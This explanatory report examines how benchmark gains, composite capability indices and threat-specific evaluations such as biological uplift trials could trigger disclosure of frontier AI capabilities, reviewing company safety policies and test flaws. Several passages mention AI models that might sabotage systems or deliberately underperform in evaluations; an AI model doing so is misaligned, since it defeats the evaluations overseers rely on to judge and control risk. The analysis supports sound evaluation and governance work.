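# Broad Benchmark Gains and Threat-Specific Evaluations as Triggers for Disclosing AI Capabilities

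## Disclosure triggers and the two kinds of test result

A disclosure trigger is a defined event or test result that obliges a developer of advanced AI to inform a regulator or the public. The obligation may come from a law or from a published promise by the developer. Developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it after training. They can then use it inside the company, known as internal deployment, long before they release it or without ever releasing it. During that time, outsiders know only what the developer tells them. A trigger sets in advance when the developer must tell them something.

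Two kinds of test result can mark that point. A broad benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that aims to measure general ability, such as a few hundred programming problems that a computer marks right or wrong. A composite index estimates a single capability number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks. A threat-model evaluation tests whether an AI model removes an obstacle on a stated path to harm. This path, called the threat model, names the actor, the steps, the obstacles and the outcome. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a simple example. If experts believe that poor laboratory skills stop novices from making a biological weapon, evaluators can check whether a model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures.

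### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts: an observation, a threshold, a person who decides whether the observation meets the threshold, an audience, a deadline and the content that must be disclosed. The threshold doesn't have to be a test score; some laws determine which models they cover by the amount of computing power used to train them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a trigger with all six parts. Under it, the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analysed in public. Only two kinds of risk count. One is high-stakes misalignment, roughly the danger that a model with wide access to sensitive systems commits sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. The other is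 automated R&D, where models replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. The observation is whatever evidence the company holds about the model, and the threshold is a significant increase in risk, with no number attached. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met, the audience is the public, and the content is an account of how the model's capabilities and tendencies change the earlier analyses.

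The 30 days start when the company itself makes the determination, not when it gets the test result or first uses the model internally, so it can delay disclosure by deliberating slowly without breaking the promise. This trigger also excludes chemical and biological weapons, which count only when Anthropic releases a model to the public. That is reasonable if outsiders need access to do harm, but less so if somebody steals the model. The requirement for Anthropic's regular Risk Reports is firmer. These reports, due every three to six months, must cover any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Staff can establish whether that is happening much more easily than they can agree on what is significant.

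OpenAI moved faster in August 2026, although it had no deadline to meet. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is its public notice about Astra, a model it had not yet released. The night before the notice, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's own rules apparently did not require the notice. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to publish findings with each frontier model release, but Astra was still some way from release, so another developer with the same rules could have waited until launch.

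### Leadership, regulator, public

A duty to notify a company's own leadership is the easiest to write. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes one from Magic, a company that builds coding models, in its policy comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Magic's engineers must immediately tell the leadership team and the board if they see a model exceed set scores on coding benchmarks. The board can then stop development, but the notice doesn't reach anyone outside the company.

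A regulator can receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, and can compare one developer with another. California, for example, requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A confidential filing does little to help hospitals, software maintainers or independent researchers, who need published information to prepare for a new capability or dispute the developer's interpretation of it. Publication also reaches people who would misuse the information, so companies redact their reports. Anthropic permits redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

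### From a benchmark score to a possible harm

Safety teams often use benchmarks as evidence that a model is safe. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model with an older one that it judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is also safe. A disclosure trigger has to treat a higher score as a reason for concern, and that inference is harder to defend.

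Inferring general ability from the score assumes that the score reflects only ability. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data, raises scores without a matching gain in ability. Saturation hides real gains, because once models score near a test's practical maximum, their scores no longer distinguish them. Differences in prompts or tools between test runs can also shift a score.

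Inferring a model's ability in a dangerous field from its general ability assumes that the two rise together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks in mathematical reasoning, science and problem solving because their results tend to correlate with results in specialised domains. It also acknowledges that models can perform similarly on general tests even when one of them has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. A disclosure trigger based on the general score would miss that improvement.

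The last step, from ability to harm, assumes that lacking this ability was what held people back. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures a ladder made of expertise, money, materials and access, with a gate at the height where a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. AI can add rungs, but actors start with different parts already built. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges. With the same benchmark score, it would leave a novice nowhere near a weapon but might give a state with nuclear facilities something it lacked.

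### From a proxy task to an actual risk

Threat-model evaluations avoid the leap from general ability, but they need assumptions about the path instead. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways in which a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones. They then try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and if it can, they act, for example by holding back the release. A reassuring result depends on three assumptions:

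1. The evaluators have considered every relevant path to harm.
2. Success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous task, so that no other route exists.
3. Elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance, was good enough.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for risks from human misuse, because evaluators can hope to know what the attackers know. They currently see no way to justify them for AI systems that act on their own, which might find a route no human had considered or deliberately underperform in the test.

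Elicitation also goes wrong in more ordinary ways. The change log for Anthropic's safety policy includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

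Many of these tests rely on the second assumption, that any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. If that holds, a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. Such a test is called a rule-out evaluation. Failing it is evidence of safety, but passing it leaves open whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI accepts this limit for some of its own evaluations, yet it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

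As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the decision comes to depend on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of the earlier Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A comparison of capability between two models therefore triggered the report, even though Anthropic had found that the threat-specific threshold was not crossed.

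Evaluators can get closer to the actual risk by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. In the Frontier Model Forum's version, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success rates. The evaluators don't need to have guessed the right obstacle, but it matters how many of the steps to an attack the trial covers. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model did far better than internet users at writing a protocol for recovering a virus, and a laboratory trial in which AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage task.

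### Six tests of a good trigger

Either kind of result can make a poor trigger, and for different reasons. Six questions allow a comparison:

1. Misses: does the trigger stay silent when risk has changed materially?
2. False alarms: does it fire when risk has not changed materially?
3. Lead time: how long after it fires does the capability become usable by those who could do harm?
4. Resistance to gaming: can the developer, or the model, alter the result without altering the risk?
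5. Cost: how much money, expert labour and delay does it take to get the result?
6. Checking: can an outsider understand the result and verify it?

A developer can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, as OpenAI does when it assumes a model has reached a threshold that it cannot rule out. This approach can severely disrupt a developer's work. When OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, it paused all internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

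Lead time is the hardest of the six to promise. An early-warning test looks for precursor abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart observe that it works only if these appear well before the dangerous ability does. Nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, or whether there will be one. Anthropic reported this problem in 2024. Its first safety policy had mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin between the level at which its tests would trigger an alarm and the dangerous ability itself. The company's techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, and in one domain it relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and the company may test more often if progress is reducing the margin.

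Broad benchmarks are cheaper to run and easier to check than threat-specific evaluations. Automated tests run quickly, and anyone with access to the model can repeat a public one. Uplift studies need experts and volunteers, take longer, and involve details that evaluators may have good reason to withhold. A developer can game either kind of test, by training a model on material close to a public benchmark, or by making only a weak attempt to elicit the capability in a threat-specific evaluation and then reporting that the model failed.

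### What company safety frameworks do with the results

Leading developers have built their safety frameworks on threat-specific capability thresholds. METR compared the published policies of twelve companies in December 2025 and found such thresholds in nine. The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI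 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, so this one may soon be replaced.

Broad benchmarks play a smaller part in these frameworks, which mostly use them to choose which models need the expensive tests. Google considers general benchmark performance, among other factors, when deciding whether a new version of a model differs enough from the last one to need a fresh assessment. Under Magic's policy, as excerpted by METR, a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, commits the company to putting a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before substantial further development.

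When a model crosses a threat-specific threshold, developers' policies usually require more protection. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) in eleven, and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level in biology. At the Critical level, it requires a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and protections. Its 2026 policy keeps the thresholds but separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone.

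Publication mostly follows a product release or a schedule, though Anthropic's 30-day rule is an exception. Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing will help safety. A model can therefore reach the critical level without triggering even this disclosure if Google considers its safeguards sufficient.

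## FrontierMath and the Epoch Capabilities Index: what a rising score shows

A disclosure trigger based on a broad benchmark works only while better models still score higher on it than worse ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to build a mathematics test that would last. More than 60 mathematicians helped it write original, unpublished problems for FrontierMath, and when Epoch released the test in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The first 300 problems fell into three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory research at the level of an early doctoral student. Models improved so quickly that Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 problems in 2025. Most of the problem writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath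 Tier 4* (2026). Each spent a few weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run code, but it must then submit a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

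When Epoch launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Across all runs, the models had solved three problems in total, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of high-effort runs. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in January 2026 with 31%, according to the news article *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% in March. On 12 June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch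 declared the tier saturated.

Two of the 43 problems now in the tier are public and don't count, so a score of 97.6% means 40 right out of 41. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Astra's approach is better evidence of mathematical ability than the extra point on its score.

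The result came late as a warning to the public. OpenAI published it in *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI), its announcement of the model's release, but had published its notice about Astra's cyber capability the month before.

The 5% and the 97.6% are also scores on different tests. While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Epoch then started an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed each one. The version Epoch released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven. Epoch noted that scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same. Part of the rise from 38% in March to 88% in June therefore came from fixing the test. Measuring how much requires comparing the same model's scores on both versions.

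### Why ten points has no fixed meaning

Even on a fixed set of sound problems, equal increases in score don't correspond to equal increases in ability. Most tests mix easy and hard questions. A weak model fails nearly all of them, and a slight improvement lets it answer only a few more. The same improvement lets a mid-range model answer many more, while a very strong model has almost none left to gain. Plotted against ability, the score forms an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

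That curve is usually the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. Inverting the formula converts a score p back to x = ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 5% gives −2.94 and a score of 15% gives −1.73, so rising from 5% to 15% takes a gain of about 1.2 units of ability. The curve is symmetrical, so rising from 85% to 95% takes the same gain. Rising from 45% to 55% takes only 0.4 units, a third as much.

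If a developer promised to notify a regulator whenever a new model scored ten points higher than the last, the duty would be hard to trigger when the benchmark was new, easy to trigger in the middle of its life, and hard again as scores neared the top. Once a model had passed 90%, no successor could trigger it, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

Near the top, the estimate of ability also depends heavily on single problems. On a test of 41 problems, going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds about 0.1 units to the estimate, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.7. A perfect score gives no finite estimate, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinity. Ordinary variation between runs can easily change a score by one problem. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, and it solved six problems each time, but not the same six.

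Faulty questions make this worse because they lower the top of the curve. When the answer key is wrong, a model loses the point for a correct solution. If a tenth of the questions are faulty in this way, the best possible score is 90%, and the curve flattens out just below that. The table shows the gain in ability behind four ten-point rises, first for a sound test and then for the faulty one.

| Rise in score | Gain if the ceiling is 100% | Gain if the ceiling is 90% |
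|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 75% to 85% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 85% to 95% | 1.2 | impossible |

Someone who doesn't know the ceiling would read the rise from 75% to 85% as half the advance it was. The ceiling on the original Tier 4 may have been much lower than 90%. Nineteen of its 50 problems had errors, and if every error had caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Errors may also have distorted earlier forecasts. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI) reached the conclusion in its title by pooling the results of many repeated runs on the first three tiers, when GPT-5 was a leading model. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach probably contained errors.

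Nobody knows how many other benchmarks would do as badly in an audit. In October 2026 Epoch began a series of reviews of benchmark quality, which Stewart (2026) describes as an auditing initiative in *The Epoch Brief*. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes that they are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them.

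Test conditions can matter as much as the questions. EconoTimes (2026) reports two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation recorded 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher number. A rule that names a benchmark and a score, but not the version, harness and budget, lets the developer choose between results that differ by 37 points.

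### Contamination, and how evaluators look for it

Contamination raises scores, unlike faulty questions, which lower them. The simplest case is when somebody posts the questions and answers online and a developer collects that page, along with billions of others, as training data. The model can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Training on a translation of a question, or on a textbook version with different numbers, can help the model nearly as much. A developer may also hold the questions for legitimate reasons and train on them by accident or on purpose.

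It isn't always clear which solutions should count. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum, drawing on the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model repeats a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that would pass as legitimate research. In one unclear case, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, but it had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. This broke no rule, because Epoch allows web searches on FrontierMath. Finding a forgotten paper is a useful skill, but not the one the problem's author meant to test.

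FrontierMath's problems are private, which closes off the most common route, but not to OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark. Before the June revision, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. This arrangement became controversial after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, when earlier models could solve only 2%. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, an essay, criticizes the lack of full transparency around the announcement.

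Epoch can use the material it kept back, known as a held-out set, to check whether a model has trained on the problems OpenAI has. Such a model should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch found that on Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it didn't (55%). On the first three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

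These figures are good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but they cannot exclude a smaller effect. Epoch had held back the solutions to only 53 problems in the first three tiers. With so few, the score gap between those problems and the rest has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a real boost of ten points would usually go undetected. OpenAI also had the text of every private problem in those tiers, so the comparison can reveal only the effect of having Epoch's solutions, not the effect of solutions that a company with strong mathematicians or models could work out itself.

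Another common way to check for memorisation is to write new questions after a model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new sets. A sharp drop suggests that the model had memorised the old questions, unless the new ones are harder. To help tell which, evaluators can give both sets to a model trained before the old test was published. If that model's score drops too, difficulty is the more likely cause. Evaluators have to keep paying for new questions because each set can end up in the training data of later models.

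Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Evaluators change the names, the numbers or the order of the possible answers, and see whether the model still succeeds. This catches a model that memorized specific text, but not one that learned the method for that question from a close copy, since the method still works after the change. None of these checks detects heavy practice on a test's style, which can raise scores on old, altered and new questions while barely improving the model's abilities elsewhere.

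The largest documented gap comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the benchmark ExploitBench. The model's score falls to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on an Italian technology site. Old flaws could inflate a score because advisories, fixes and sometimes working attack code appear online once a flaw is public, and a model trained on them starts with part of the answer.

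The rebuilt tasks may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole 61-point gap between the two scores. Separating the two effects would require results from other models or human experts on both versions. It is also unclear which score a trigger should use. Attackers exploit known flaws in systems that nobody has updated, so a model's recall of old vulnerabilities is itself dangerous. But OpenAI's "Critical" level concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, for which the 39% score is the better guide. Unlike the 100% score, it also leaves room to measure improvement in the next model.

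### Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a rule tied to any one of them would have to be replaced repeatedly. A composite index avoids this by linking many tests. The method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Suppose one group takes exams A and B, and another takes B and C. An analyst can use the scores on B to compare the groups' ability, and then work out how A compares with C in difficulty, even though nobody took both.

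Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, σ is the same logistic curve as before, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

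The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version of this work. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index explains that it combines 41 benchmarks. Its scale is easier to read, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula is the same, but the fitting is now Bayesian, so each model gets a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a rule to deal with saturation. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after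 an adjustment that makes scores comparable across benchmarks.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. If a model's index rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A rule triggered by a ten-point gain in benchmark score would just be met on WeirdML, while the gain on ARC-AGI would be more than twice the threshold. A rule written in index points would treat the two cases alike, because the index rises by five points in both.

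All this assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say it can't do so fully, but it does well enough to be useful. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found an average correlation of 0.73. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, though this figure is slightly inflated because each benchmark is also used to calculate the index.

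Ho and colleagues tested whether such an index could serve as an alarm, using simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. When noise was moderate and the speedup affected every model, their method detected it within two to three months. But in simulations with no change in pace, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag a possible acceleration that people should then investigate. The method is therefore much better suited to triggering a duty to send a regulator a short notice than a duty to stop work.

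The method's result on real data is harder to interpret. It found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. That would not have set off the alarm, which had a threshold of 2, but a threshold of 1.9 would have been met. The fit also used more than a year of later results, which a regulator in the summer of 2024 would not have had. Anthropic applies its own slope test to an internal version of the index, built mostly on private benchmarks. That version's scores are not comparable with the public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*).

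### What the index cannot cure

If a law uses benchmark scores to trigger disclosure, someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and that choice can determine which models the law covers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162. But in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. A law that required disclosure of every new record would therefore have applied to Astra under the ECI but not under the Intelligence Index.

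Smaller choices also affect the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count twice, even though no model has answered any new questions. Funding is another concern because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and a disclosure rule would bind both companies. However, Epoch owns the index outright and publishes its code.

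Developers can also choose which scores to report. Epoch limits the effect of this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, as it explains in its *FAQ* (Epoch AI). This works for models that outsiders can access, but the only scores for a model in internal deployment may be the developer's own.

A model's index value can also change slightly when nobody has retested the model, because Epoch fits all the data together and new results for other models affect the fit. This hardly matters in a ranking, but in a law, a rival's test results could push a model over the legal threshold and cause its developer to miss a deadline. To prevent this, the rule would have to name a frozen version of the index, which would then become outdated like any other benchmark.

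The index depends on hard tests, and there are few at the frontier. When only a handful of models do well on a new benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The four-score rule would also force Epoch to leave out a model that scored above 90% on nearly everything until somebody wrote harder tests, so the most capable model could have no index value.

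Harder tests exist, but they can be too hard to show differences between models. Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Those four may still differ greatly in ability, as may models that score near 100% on the older tier. An index needs problems of intermediate difficulty, but in a few months the mathematics tests went from almost too easy for the best models to almost too hard.

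Finally, a single overall score doesn't show which ability improved. Lee also calculated separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but reached only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall score of 166 hides this difference, which matters to anyone preparing for harm because mathematical ability is relevant to cryptography and programming ability to cyberattacks.

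Separate indices for each field solve part of the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, they can reveal a sudden jump in one field, but not whether one field has advanced faster than another over several years, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. They also require enough benchmarks in the field. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to make a cyber version. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index value despite great ability in one domain.

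## Biological uplift: from written protocols to laboratory trials

A composite index cannot show whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and nobody can test this directly, so evaluators use substitutes. The cheapest are exam questions about laboratory work. Some developers also ask specialists to plan an attack with a model's help and judge how useful it was. Other trials compare written plans by people with and without a model, and the most realistic ones have beginners do a harmless version of the work in a laboratory. In 2025 and 2026, the tests closer to the real task gave less alarming results than the exam questions did.

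### Exam questions and expert opinion

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of practical questions about virology laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, the test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore indicates knowledge that an attacker would need, but not the ability to carry out an attack.

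The questions are hard even for specialists, who scored 22.1% on average. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Until then, developers could use such tests as rule-out evaluations, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to help an attacker much. That argument no longer held once models outscored the experts, and the scores did not measure how much danger the models posed.

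A rule requiring disclosure when a model matched human experts would have applied to o3, but the choice of test alone can shift the deadline by more than a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared them with people who held doctorates or had similar experience. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models overtook these experts on open-ended biology questions at the start of 2024 and on troubleshooting in mid-2024, but not on troubleshooting from photographs until mid-2025.

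Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, covers more of the steps toward causing harm than an exam does. Anthropic uses a scale from 0, for help no better than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts in the world could provide. More than a dozen specialists used it to rate Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a median rating of 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

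These ratings are opinions, and the experts giving them may be poorly placed to judge. Several found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about, and one warned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to spot mistakes outside one's own field. Panels are also small enough for one person's rating to affect the overall result. When Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5.1, two chemists rated it as highly as its predecessor and a third gave it a 0.

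### Written plans and the odds of success

Trials of written plans compare groups of people instead of relying on opinion. In one trial, the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

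Odds are not the same as probability. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.522, and converting back, 0.522/1.522, gives a probability of 34%. The same ratio means very different things at different baselines:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | Times as likely to succeed |
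|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". The underlying figure is an odds ratio of 4.7, so that wording is roughly right only if very few people succeed without a model. A disclosure rule that used an odds ratio as its threshold would be similarly ambiguous, because 4.7 could mean three or four extra successes per hundred attempts or more than thirty, depending on the success rate without a model.

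Researchers make this mistake too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems and describes those with a model as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so it roughly tripled, which is still a large effect. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with a model. The second score is above the average Anthropic gives for experts, although the novices and experts may not have answered the same questions.

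Results from planning trials have grown more worrying as models have improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human trials since 2023. Two from 2024, including Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. In a later trial, scores with Claude Sonnet 4 were 1.70 times those without a model, and scores with the more capable Claude Opus 4 were 2.53 times as high.

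The trial for Mythos Preview was more demanding. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

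Because one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, the average number of failures can fall a long way before anyone produces a working protocol. A trigger based on working protocols would not have fired for Mythos Preview, even though the error count showed clear progress. Results from such small groups are also noisy. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who later used its successor, possibly because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

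### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Following a biological protocol takes practical skills, such as keeping cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with this laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

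The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

A result is not statistically significant when chance alone could easily have produced it, but the true effect may still not be zero. If the true rate with the internet is 6.6%, the interval allows for a rate between 1.6% and 17% with a model, so the models could have seriously hindered or helped.

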